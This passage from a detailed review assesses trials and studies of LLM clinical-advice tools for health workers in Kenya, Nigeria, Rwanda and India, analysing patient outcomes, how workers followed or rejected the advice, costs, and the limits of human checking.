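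Officers also seem to have learnt from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and barely changed in the other group. However, relying on such tools for longer could also weaken clinicians' skills.

### A trial that followed the patients

Four days after that study ended, a team that included three of its Penda researchers began enrolling patients in a randomised trial at all 16 clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that 52 clinical officers had AI Consult, again running on GPT-4o, and 51 used the same medical record system without it. The researchers added no incentives to follow the advice. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock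 options in Penda.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This could be a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or a death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians from a panel of six then reviewed each possible failure. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which officers had the tool.

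The main analysis covered 9,347 of the 9,691 patients enrolled. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher odds. The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult helps patients get better, though a modest benefit remains possible.

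The records did improve when officers had the tool. Physicians compared 2,000 of them, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. Some of this may be GPT-4o's wording, since officers could copy suggestions into their notes. The researchers mostly found no change in the particular decisions they examined. Among patients with a fever of 38°C or more, 76% received antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the other group, a gap too small to mean much. Officers with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure in adults or malnutrition in young children.

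Better decisions may also do little for the average patient at clinics like these. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions seen in primary care clear up by themselves. If an officer corrects a doubtful prescription for a cold, for example, it may not change how the patient feels two weeks later.

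Running GPT-4o cost about 4 US cents per patient in the trial. Agweyu and colleagues calculated a cost of half a cent per visit for the first version, which ran only when an officer asked. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group, more than the cost of the model. Neither figure for the model includes building and maintaining the software or training the staff.

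### Why the adjusted result favours AI Consult

Slightly more patients had a treatment failure with AI Consult, yet the adjusted result favours it. The trial's researchers do not explain this, but the most likely reason is that the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other group, while the Pipeline clinic saw 2% and 13% respectively. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients at those clinics will look worse whatever the tool does.

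Invented numbers for two clinics show how this can reverse a result:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 failures in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 failures in 1,000 (1.0%) | 36 failures in 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics together | 100 failures in 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 failures in 4,000 (1.9%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall because three-quarters of its patients attended the clinic where failure is common. The adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within the same clinic and also accounts for officers whose patients do unusually well or badly. It was part of the trial's main analysis, so there is no sign that the researchers chose it after seeing a disappointing raw result.

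The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it is uncertain. It rests on 196 failures spread over 103 officers and 16 clinics, so a few more or fewer at one clinic could change it. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all the clinics, so the estimates would tend to agree even if each clinic's data were noisy.

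### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and how the officers responded to them. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%, and neutral in the rest. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The physicians considered the officer's choice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. It would be easy to read this as the share of refusals that were wrong, but it covers all 1,000 choices, including those where the officer did as the alert advised. The counts in the trial's flow chart make it possible to separate them:

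| What the officer did | Advice safe or mostly safe | Advice neutral | Advice to some degree unsafe | Choice justified | Choice not justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully (195) | 180 | 6 | 9 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly (573) | 532 | 25 | 16 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it (232) | 206 | 9 | 17 | 18 | 214 |
| All alerts (1,000) | 918 | 40 | 42 | 284 | 716 |

The physicians disagreed with 92% of the refusals, 85% of the decisions to follow part of the advice and 8% of the decisions to follow all of it. Fewer than a third of the choices they disagreed with were refusals. In most of the others, the officer had read the alert and followed only part of its advice.

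Some of the 716 choices that the physicians judged unjustified were probably sensible. The physicians thought officers were justified in fully following 180 alerts, which is exactly the number of fully followed alerts with safe advice. This suggests that the physicians judged an officer's choice largely by whether the advice was good. But an officer may have a reason to leave out part of some good advice, such as a patient being unable to pay for another test, and may not write the reason down.

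The table also shows that officers had some ability to tell safe advice from unsafe advice, since they rejected 22% of the safe advice and 40% of the unsafe advice. A human check can add safety of its own only if the person checking has this ability. But officers were about as likely to follow unsafe advice in full (21%) as safe advice (20%). There were only 42 unsafe alerts, so a handful of different decisions would noticeably change the percentages for unsafe advice.

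Officers rejected 17 pieces of unsafe advice and 206 pieces of safe advice, about 12 safe for every unsafe one, because so much of the advice was sound. These counts don't show whether the freedom to refuse did more harm than good, since one dangerous prescription can matter more than many missed improvements. If Penda had required its officers to obey every red alert, they would have acted on more of the unsafe advice and much more of the safe advice.

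Officers followed 25 of the 42 unsafe alerts (60%) at least in part, which is consistent with automation bias. But they followed 78% of the safe alerts at least in part, so they were more likely to follow safe advice than unsafe advice, the reverse of what Agweyu and colleagues found with the first version. The tool's design may explain the difference. A red alert always challenges something the officer has written, so the officer has to act to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. This makes red alerts a fairer test of judgement than replies that could simply agree with a mistake.

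Penda's officers had the power to decide. They could see the patient, knew the local drugs and tests, and often kept to their own plan after a direct warning. They had more control than an ASHA has over a cough score. But in the physicians' judgment, the software had correctly flagged many of the plans that officers kept.

### How far the results apply beyond Penda

Penda is a favourable place to test a tool like this. It is a private network in a big city, it already audited its clinicians' work, and its clinics have laboratories, pharmacies and a shared digital record. Its care was already fairly good, so a weaker clinic might have more room to improve with the same advice, but might also be less able to use it. For example, an officer in a rural clinic with no laboratory cannot follow an alert that recommends a blood test.

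Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) put a different LLM tool into routine newborn care at two public facilities in Kenya, as reported in *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*. Their evaluation was early-stage, so it provides little evidence about whether such tools make patients healthier.

Some officers in the Penda trial's comparison group had probably already learnt from the AI tool. The first version had been open to officers at every clinic in 2024, and half of the clinicians in the 2025 study had used the second version until days before the trial began. Officers at the same clinic could also discuss cases with one another, and a software error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool. All of this would make the two groups more alike and hide part of any benefit.

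The trial was also too small to reliably detect an effect of the likely size. The researchers planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, but the adjusted estimate was a fall of about a quarter. The University of Birmingham's account suggests that detecting modest effects on hospital admissions or deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

The same problem limits what the trial can show about rare harm. Across both groups there were 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to AI Consult. This is reassuring about common harms, but a harm that occurred in none of 4,693 patients could still have a true rate as high as about 1 in 1,600. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so that rate would mean about 250 cases of serious harm annually.

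GPT-4o is an old model, and Penda chose it partly because it answered quickly. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five other models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases. A better model would presumably give fewer unsafe alerts and miss fewer errors. But officers left most of GPT-4o's good advice partly or wholly unused, and a written test of a newer model cannot show whether they would treat its advice differently.

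## Could health workers in Nigeria tell good AI advice from bad?

Community health extension workers (CHEWs) at two clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria, were only slightly more likely to follow AI advice that fitted a doctor's plan than advice that did not. They were better at choosing among suggestions about drugs than about tests. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had a doctor examine each patient straight after the CHEW, whereas the physicians who judged the advice in the Kenyan studies had only read the records.

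### How the study worked

EHA Clinics, a private company, runs both clinics. CHEWs see most patients at one and doctors at the other, but in the study every patient saw a CHEW first and then a doctor.

The CHEW took a history, examined the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and drugs. Some of the drugs depended on a positive test. The clinic's record system sent these notes to an LLM, which returned written advice. The CHEW could then revise the plan or leave it unchanged, and the researchers kept both versions. The CHEW told the patient nothing about the illness and did not order any of the tests or drugs.

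The doctor then saw the patient independently, made a diagnosis and decided on the treatment. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients who had relevant symptoms and met certain age and sex criteria. That evening or the next day, the doctor looked at the test results and rated the CHEW's two plans, labelled A and B, without knowing which one came after the LLM's advice.

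The doctor made every treatment decision, so the CHEWs had no formal authority over these patients. The study tests whether they could judge the AI's advice, which they would need to do to have effective control in a clinic without a doctor.

The same worker wrote both plans for the same patient, so the comparison avoids the uneven groups that complicated the Kenyan trial. It cannot separate the effect of the LLM's advice from the benefit of looking at a plan twice, but that benefit would make the revised plans look better.

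Abaluck's registry entry for the trial, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (2025), identifies the model as o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The researchers instructed it to act as a senior doctor and give short, practical advice. They gave it a list of the clinic's tests and asked it to recommend one only when the diagnosis or treatment depended on the result.

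The full sample has 660 visits with 21 CHEWs between 30 January and 26 May 2025. For the first few weeks, an error in the record system meant that doctors always read the CHEW's original plan first. Doctors tended to rate whichever plan they read first more harshly, so this would have made the revised plans look better. The researchers therefore discarded the doctors' ratings from those weeks, leaving 491 visits from 25 February onwards, with ratings for 450 patients. They kept all 660 visits for the laboratory results and for direct comparisons between plans, which the reading order could not affect.

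### The workers saw an improvement and the doctors mostly did not

The CHEWs took the LLM's advice seriously, changing the prescriptions in 54% of their plans, the diagnosis in 41% and the tests in 33%. After 95% of encounters, they reported that the LLM had helped them give better care. They reported a mistake by the LLM in only 0.5% of encounters, yet 10 of the 18 who answered the question in an exit survey agreed that its advice had contained errors. CHEWs had to write an explanation when they reported an error during the study, which may have discouraged some from reporting errors.

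The doctors judged about 64% of the original plans to be wrong in some way, so the LLM had many errors to correct. That share was only 0.9 percentage points lower in the revised plans, with a margin of error from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2. This rules out a large drop in the errors that doctors saw at these two clinics.

The plans improved slightly in some ways. The share that lacked a drug the patient needed fell from 38% to 36%, and the share that lacked care instructions fell from 41% to 39%. But the number of tests that doctors thought unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

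Because some errors do far more harm than others, the doctors also estimated how much healthy time a patient would lose under the CHEW's plan compared with the doctor's own. In the worked examples that came with the scale, a child given an unnecessary antibiotic loses about 5 hours of healthy life, while a child whose uncomplicated malaria goes untreated loses 11 weeks, because a few such children die. The average loss under the original plans was about 1,018 hours, or 42 days. Under the revised plans it was 147 hours lower, but a few very serious cases dominate this average, and the true effect could be anything from 840 hours less to 545 hours more. For about half of the patients, the doctors saw no difference in harm between the two plans.

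Prejudice against AI is unlikely to explain the poor result, because the doctors tended to give better ratings to the plan they believed the LLM had influenced. They identified the revised plan correctly for 50% of patients, guessed wrongly for 36% and were unsure about the rest.

### What the laboratory tests found

The test results do not depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. The table shows how many patients would have been tested under each plan. It counts patients without relevant symptoms as free of the condition, even if nobody tested them.

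| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients with the condition** | **15** | **15** | **49** |
| Tested under the CHEW's original plan | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Tested under the CHEW's revised plan | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Tested under the doctor's plan | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| **Patients without the condition** | **560** | **339** | **400** |
| Tested under the CHEW's original plan | 300 | 25 | 37 |
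| Tested under the CHEW's revised plan | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Tested under the doctor's plan | 129 | 11 | 16 |

After the LLM's advice, the CHEWs ordered 22 fewer malaria tests for people without malaria, which saved effort in a dry season when few patients had the disease. The advice also led them to order 36 more tests for infection or anaemia in people who had neither, and they found one more patient with each condition. A urine test costs about 50 US cents, so finding even one more case may justify the extra urine tests. But the CHEWs still missed 44 of the 49 patients with anaemia.

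Treatment barely changed either. About 7% of the CHEWs' treatment decisions for the three conditions were wrong, judged against the test results, both before and after the advice.

The LLM's advice to one CHEW was to "ensure the malaria RDT test is positive" before starting treatment (an RDT is a rapid diagnostic test). The CHEW misunderstood, removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. This patient did have malaria, so the drug would have been right by luck. But fewer than 3% of the patients had malaria, and for most of the others the same change would have meant an unnecessary drug and less reason to look for the real illness.

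This case is hard to count as either accepted or rejected advice. The CHEW received a sound suggestion and did the opposite. The CHEW was free to accept or reject the suggestion, but that freedom is of little use to someone who has misread it.

### Why academic reviewers preferred the revised plans

Three academic doctors in Kano, each with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine, also reviewed the community health extension workers' plans for 59 patients. Two of the three doctors read each case, including the treating doctor's notes and the test results, without knowing which plan followed the LLM's advice.

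They clearly preferred the revised plans. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and that share was 16 percentage points lower in the revised ones. They thought 20% of the original plans risked lasting harm, and that share fell by 8 points after revision. For the same 59 patients, the treating doctors found errors in 93% of the original plans. That share was only 4 points lower in the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance.

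The researchers picked these patients because the treating doctor had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans, so the academic reviewers' preference may not hold for the other patients. But how the patients were picked cannot explain why two groups of doctors disagreed about the same people.

Most of the disagreement seems to come from cases of uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM often prompted CHEWs to address it, and the academic reviewers gave more credit for this than the treating doctors did. In one published example, a patient had a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107. The LLM first recommended measuring the pressure again and treating it if it stayed high. It also warned that naproxen, the painkiller in the plan, could raise the pressure. But the researchers had instructed the LLM to give high blood pressure low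 priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease.

The academic reviewers may have been right. They had more training, and a doctor treating a sore leg may give too little weight to the risk that untreated high blood pressure will cause a stroke years later. But the treating doctors had met the patients. They may have doubted that the patients would take daily tablets for years, or thought the advice did not address what the patients had come in for. Nobody followed the patients long enough to find out who was right.

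Reviewers who work from notes can see whether a plan matches the recorded facts, but not what the health worker failed to ask or write down. In Kano, reviewers also had the treating doctor's notes. Reviewers in other studies had less information. In *Evaluating frontline health workers responses to patient inquiries*, Moosa, Malumi and colleagues found that 36 Nigerian doctors, nurses and community health workers gave better written answers to health questions with ChatGPT's help, but the researchers rated only the answers, not patient care. In Kenya too, notes were rated better, but there was no evidence that patients did better (Michigan Public, 2026).

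The doctors in Kano often disagreed about harm. The treating doctor and the academic reviewers agreed barely more often than they would by chance on whether a plan would cause short-term harm. A community health extension worker (CHEW) with three years of training can't be expected to reliably tell good advice from bad where doctors disagree.

### Which suggestions the workers followed

The researchers used GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, to split the advice into separate suggestions and compare each one with the treating doctor's plan. A suggestion could move the CHEW's plan towards the doctor's, for example by adding a test the doctor had also ordered, or away from it, for example by adding a drug the doctor had not prescribed. GPT-5 then compared the CHEW's two plans to see which suggestions the CHEW had followed.

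The LLM suggested 3.76 changes per patient. Of these, 1.98 would have moved the CHEW's plan closer to the doctor's, 1.32 would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither. CHEWs followed 37% of the suggestions that moved towards the doctor's plan (0.739 of 1.980) and 34% of those that moved away (0.444 of 1.324), so they were only a little better than chance at telling the two apart.

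The table breaks this down by type of suggestion, scaled to 1,000 patients. The four types add up to slightly less than the total.

| Type of suggestion | Towards the doctor's plan | Of which followed | Away from the doctor's plan | Of which followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 488 | 252 (52%) | 429 | 150 (35%) |
| Laboratory tests | 369 | 178 (48%) | 486 | 219 (45%) |
| Advice to the patient | 362 | 122 (34%) | 157 | 18 (11%) |
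| History and examination | 733 | 178 (24%) | 219 | 50 (23%) |
| **All suggestions** | **1,980** | **739 (37%)** | **1,324** | **444 (34%)** |

CHEWs were noticeably better at choosing among suggestions about drugs and advice to patients than among suggestions about tests, where they showed almost no ability to tell which ones a doctor would order. This is consistent with the laboratory results, which showed that the extra tests went mostly to people who did not need them.

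The overall rates understate how good the CHEWs' judgment was. More than a third of the suggestions that agreed with the doctor were about the history or examination, and CHEWs seldom acted on those, perhaps because doing so meant going back to the patient with more questions. The suggestions that disagreed with the doctor were more often about tests, which CHEWs readily added or dropped. If both groups had contained the same mix of suggestion types, the gap between how often CHEWs followed each group would have been about 10 percentage points instead of 4.

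Measured against the doctor's plan, the CHEWs did better by choosing which of the LLM's prescription suggestions to follow than they would have done by following them all. For each 1,000 patients, they made 252 changes towards the doctor's plan and 150 away from it, a net gain of 102. Following every suggestion would have meant 488 changes towards the plan and 429 away from it, a net gain of 59.

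For tests, following every suggestion would have produced a net loss of 117. The CHEWs' choices reduced the loss to 41, but they would have done better to ignore all the advice on tests. Across all types of suggestion, following every one would have produced a net gain of 656. The CHEWs achieved 295 because they passed over so many suggestions that agreed with the doctor. Much the same happened with the red alerts in Kenya. These totals give every change equal weight, although a question added to the history may matter far less than a wrong drug.

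The apparent gain for prescriptions is also doubtful. When the researchers compared the drugs in the plans directly, the revised plans had about 5 more drugs per 100 patients that the doctor had not prescribed, and no clear fall in the number of missing drugs. The two measures differ somewhat, because GPT-5 could give credit for a partial improvement, while the direct count grouped similar drugs together and recorded only whether they matched. Still, if CHEWs had been filtering the advice on drugs well, the direct count should have improved too.

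Poor notes explain some of the bad advice. The researchers replaced the CHEW's account of the patient's symptoms and examination with the doctor's, kept the CHEW's plan and asked the LLM for advice again. Test suggestions that agreed with the doctor rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that disagreed fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Drug suggestions hardly changed. Even with the doctor's notes, the LLM made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the doctor's.

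### How much weight the follow rates can bear

The follow rates use the doctor's plan as the standard of good care, but doctors make mistakes. They ordered a malaria test for only 9 of the 15 patients who had malaria, while the CHEWs' original plans included one for 13. If the LLM had told a CHEW to drop the test for one of the 6 patients the doctor did not test, this method would have counted that advice as an improvement.

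The counts also depend on how an LLM sorts the suggestions. In slides with the same title as the registry entry, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) gave preliminary figures of 2.83 suggested changes per patient, with 1.38 closing the gap with the doctor and 0.73 widening it. They also counted the differences between the CHEW's plan and the doctor's, and found 3.72 per patient. The LLM made a relevant suggestion for fewer than one in ten of these, so by this measure, CHEWs could not have removed most of the differences by judging its advice better.

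A human check on the classification would settle some of this. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025), in the trial's analysis plan, also under the registry entry's title, proposed that the academic doctors should read the LLM's advice, record its mistakes and judge whether following them had made a CHEW's plan worse. The working paper gives no results from such a review. It has not been through peer review either, although World Bank staff reran the analysis and reproduced its tables, according to Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?*

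The CHEWs in Kano may have been more critical than usual because the researchers had trained them to treat the advice as potentially flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with. EHA's CHEWs are also better trained than average, as Sautmann and colleagues point out. A tired worker in a public clinic who hadn't been warned might accept more of the LLM's suggestions.

Other conditions of the study may have made it harder for the CHEWs to judge the advice. They knew that nobody would carry out their plans, so they had less reason to weigh each suggestion carefully. They also had to plan treatment for patients they would normally have referred to a doctor, which was the case in 77% of visits. o1-mini is also an old model by now, though nothing in the Kano results suggests that CHEWs would find a newer model's mistakes easier to spot.

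In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that this kind of support for frontline workers is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. That conclusion is fair for clinics like EHA's, where doctors are available. It is less certain for a remote clinic where a CHEW works alone, because the study did not take place in one.

A trial of a telephone hotline comes closer to those conditions. *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025), from the global health non-profit PATH, describes how 100 CHEWs in Kano and Oyo states can call an LLM from a basic phone and ask about the patients they are treating. Medical experts read the transcripts the same day. If an answer was unsafe, an expert phones the CHEW, and the team tries to reach the patient to correct the treatment. PATH began recruiting patients in June 2025 and planned to cover about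 3,000 encounters.

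## What changes when community health workers ask an AI tool instead of a clinician?

A community health worker (CHW) who asks an LLM a question gets an answer within seconds and at almost no cost. In Rwanda, senior doctors rated such answers above those of local clinicians. But a clinician who hears about a patient can ask questions, see the patient or take over the case. An AI tool leaves the decision with the CHW, who has less training to judge advice than Kenya's clinical officers or Nigeria's health extension workers. No published study yet seems to have examined whether CHWs who consult an LLM send the right patients to a clinic.

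### Why referral matters most

A CHW can treat some illnesses using a test and a dosing chart. For other illnesses, her main decision is whether the patient can stay at home or should go to a clinic. If she refers the patient, a nurse or doctor makes a fresh decision, so referring when she is unsure protects the patient. An AI tool's answer may instead convince her that the patient can stay at home. This spares the family a needless trip if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, no clinician hears of the case.

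Community health workers in Rwanda refer some patients too late and send others to a clinic for complaints they could have treated themselves, according to PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025). Both mistakes happen because the preset questions in the national protocols limit what the workers learn about a patient.

If 10 of 100 patients need a clinic, a community health worker who refers nobody is right 90% of the time, so a fair test has to report the sensitivity and specificity of her referrals separately.

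### How Rwandan doctors rated the answers

Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected questions from 101 community health workers (CHWs) in four Rwandan districts. At one-day workshops, the CHWs learnt to describe the patient, the background, their assessment and what they had done, and then ask their question. Over three weeks they recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Nurses rejected about one in five for faults such as missing details or poor sound, which left 5,609. Of these, 1,133 were about malaria and 802 were about the health of mothers and newborns.

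Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses wrote answers, and the researchers put the same questions to five LLMs. Six senior doctors then assessed the answers to a random sample of 524 questions. Two doctors scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, missing information, the likelihood and severity of harm, and fit with local conditions. When their scores differed by more than one point, they discussed the answer. They could not resolve their disagreements on 18 questions, so the results cover the other 506.

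For questions in English, Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 4.53. The weakest model, Meditron-70B, averaged 3.99, and the general practitioners averaged about 3.7. The general practitioners' scores also varied more by topic and were lowest in family planning.

Length explains part of the gap. The general practitioners wrote short answers, which scored 4.02 for leaving out irrelevant material but only 3.38 for including what mattered. The article does not report whether the raters knew which answers came from an LLM, but the LLM's longer, more structured style would have made many of them recognisable. A CHW with a sick child in front of her may not want the longest answer. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), Indian civil-society groups report that ASHAs tend to prefer concise replies, while patients and carers prefer longer, more reassuring ones.

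A dangerous answer can also have a high average score. One that scored 5 on ten of the points and 1 for likelihood of harm would average 4.6, slightly above Gemini-2's mean.

The doctors assessed 105 of the questions in Kinyarwanda. Meditron-70B's output was unusable. The other four models scored 0.15 points lower on average than in English, but still scored well above the clinicians. The drop might be larger in daily use, because linguists had corrected the transcripts before any model received them. The linguists also corrected the English translations. They changed about four in five of the first 2,784, but very few after the team switched to GPT-4o.

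An LLM answer cost 0.35 US cents in English and 0.44 cents in Kinyarwanda. Kinyarwanda cost more because the models split it into more tokens, the units of text that companies charge for. The researchers paid $5.43 for a general practitioner's answer and $3.80 for a nurse's, but a permanent service would probably pay less.

Checking the answers costs far more than producing them. The senior doctors received $9.17 per assessment. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that even at a tenth of that rate, checking one answer per working day for each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 CHWs would cost over $13 million a year. Producing those answers would cost about $65,000, so a health ministry that promised a human check on every answer would spend about 200 times as much on checking as on the AI.

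The comparison with clinicians is partly hypothetical, since the general practitioners and nurses wrote as if CHWs had a remote advice service. A CHW who has nobody to call may get no answer without an LLM, which strengthens the case for using one.

But the study rated only the answers and did not measure what workers did with them. A good answer leads to a good referral only if the CHW understands it, believes it and persuades the family to travel. She also has to reject bad answers, and in Kano, health extension workers followed good suggestions only slightly more often than bad ones. The questions were also clearer and more complete than those asked on a busy day, because the CHWs had practised asking them and nurses had removed the incomplete ones. A clinician can ask for missing information, but the study allowed only one question and one answer.

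### A study that records real consultations

Menon and colleagues designed a Rwandan study to follow up the question study, this time with real patients. They planned to choose 50 CHWs at random in each of two north-western districts: Nyabihu, where CHWs already use the government's protocol app, and Musanze, where they work from paper. Each CHW records about ten consultations and treats the patients as usual. The researchers remove the CHW's decision from the English transcript before giving it to GPT-4, so the model cannot copy that decision.

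For the main result, a panel of three general practitioners judges each referral decision from the transcript alone. This may favour the LLM, because the panel and the model work from the same words, while the CHW also saw the patient. If she refers a child because the child looks limp, but never says so aloud, the panel may count the referral as unnecessary. A second analysis should correct some of this, because the panel judges each referral again after learning how the patient was after 5 or 14 days and reading any form the clinic sent back. However, the study excludes emergencies and injuries, so it will not test many of the most urgent referrals.

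The percentages used to set the study's size are a poor guide to how many patients CHWs or LLMs would refer correctly. The 73.3% that Menon and colleagues assumed for CHWs and the higher scores for LLMs come from the question study's marks for agreement with medical consensus, and may simply be average marks out of 5. Meditron-70B's 79.7%, for instance, corresponds to 3.99 out of 5, its average mark in the published article. An answer can earn a 4 and still give the wrong advice about whether to refer.

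The trial is "silent", so CHWs never see the LLM's output, but PATH's announcement of the study could leave a reader thinking that the tool already guides them. It opens with an AI "knowledge assistant" that can help CHWs triage and treat patients, and explains the silent design only later. Under the protocol, GPT-4 receives an English translation, although PATH also presents the study as a test of how LLMs handle languages such as Kinyarwanda.

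PATH expected results in September 2025, and Menon and colleagues expected them by December. No results seem to have appeared by October 2026. PATH had hoped to start a phase 3 trial, a large test of the tool in patient care, by the end of 2025.

### ASHABot and its human backup

In India, CHWs have already asked an LLM their own questions. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that Microsoft Research built with Khushi Baby, a non-governmental organisation in Rajasthan. An ASHA types or speaks a question in Hindi. The chatbot searches documents that doctors have selected, including the ASHA training modules, and GPT-4 writes an answer from the results.

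If the collection doesn't contain the answer, the software replies "I don't know" to the ASHA and forwards her question to several auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise ASHAs and have 18 months of training. Once at least three of them have sent relevant replies, the software sends the ASHA the most common answer. If there are too few replies or a tie, it asks more nurse-midwives. Doctors on the research team approve new material before it enters the collection.

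ASHABot's human backup hardly worked. Twenty ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives had access to the tool for 107 days in 2024. The ASHAs asked 1,612 clinical questions, and the software forwarded 264 of them to the nurse-midwives. It sent 6,915 requests for help, and the nurse-midwives accepted 1,491. They agreed on an answer to only 19 questions, and the ASHAs waited an average of 59 hours for each answer. By then the ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere.

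The nurse-midwives had good reasons for not replying. They received no pay for the extra work, and some feared that giving a wrong answer or admitting they did not know would count against them. Questions often lacked context, and the software gave the nurse-midwives no way to ask for it. One ASHA, for example, asked about a dose without saying whether it was for the mother or the baby. One nurse-midwife left a question about walking in pregnancy unanswered because the answer depends on the woman's condition, which she could have asked about in person.

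This backup also covered only the questions that ASHABot could not answer. ASHABot grew out of software for cataract patients at a hospital, which sent every answer to an expert for checking. Ramjee and colleagues dropped that step to spare the overworked nurse-midwives, so a wrong answer could reach an ASHA with no supervisor involved.

In an earlier pilot, field staff judged 9 of 299 answers to be wrong, about 3%. Three of the nine errors came from inconsistencies in government-approved documents, for example over doses. If the same error rate had held during the deployment, about 40 of the 1,348 answers that the software itself supplied to ASHAs would have been wrong. The research team and Khushi Baby monitored the conversations, but that would be much harder with a million ASHAs.

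### Whom the ASHAs believed

Khushi Baby's field worker warned the ASHAs that ASHABot could be wrong and told them to ask their nurse-midwives when in doubt. At first, many tested it with questions they could already answer. As the answers kept matching what they knew, they checked less often. In interviews, ASHAs said they would be more inclined to believe ASHABot than a nurse-midwife if the two disagreed. ASHABot's welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry, and one ASHA reasoned that "whatever the government says is correct".

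Some community health workers also had reason to doubt their supervisors. One ASHA had seen a nurse-midwife give a deworming drug to a woman who was three months pregnant, although the usual time is the sixth month, and had reported it to a doctor.

Only one of the 18 ASHAs interviewed recalled answers from ASHABot that contradicted what she believed. She thought women should take iron tablets at night after food, but ASHABot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her nurse-midwife, who agreed with her. Ramjee and colleagues consider ASHABot's answer correct, so the nurse-midwife had confirmed the ASHA's mistake.

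ASHAs liked being able to ask questions privately. Supervisors had scolded some of them for not knowing basic facts, and several found it hard to discuss sexual health with male doctors. But privacy also meant that mistakes could stay hidden. One ASHA told the researchers that she had swapped the vaccines of two babies, aged two and a half and three and a half months, during a crowded session. ASHABot told her she could give the missed vaccines the following month. She was relieved, and said she would otherwise have gone back to the babies' homes repeatedly to check on them. The advice on timing may have been sound, but if she had asked a doctor instead, the doctor would have known about the error and could have decided whether to examine the babies.

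The advice a health worker gets also depends on what she asks. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* describes how Mani Devi, an ASHA who was worried about an underweight baby but unsure how serious the problem was, asked what a baby of that age should weigh and was told around 4 to 5 kg. That helped her judge the weight, but whether a baby needs a clinic also depends on how it is feeding and whether it is feverish or drowsy, and her question included none of this. ASHABot suggests further questions, and 59% of the ASHAs' messages were taps on these suggestions. The suggestions can bring up something an ASHA had not considered, but they also give the software a large influence over what she asks.

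ASHABot's answers also influenced patients. Two women feared that a contraceptive injection would make them permanently infertile. An ASHA showed them ASHABot's answer, that irregular periods were a temporary side effect, and both had the injection the next morning. The answer may well have relieved an unfounded fear. But Ramjee and colleagues warn that government guidelines can stress the benefits of contraceptives and play down their side effects, and a chatbot that draws on those guidelines would do the same.

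Ugandan researchers see the authority an AI tool gives community health workers as a benefit. In allAfrica's *Uganda Deploys Ai Tools to Boost Community Tuberculosis Screening*, Achilles Katamba of Makerere University says that communities trust these workers more when they use a new tuberculosis chatbot. He gives no figures on whether the workers find more patients.

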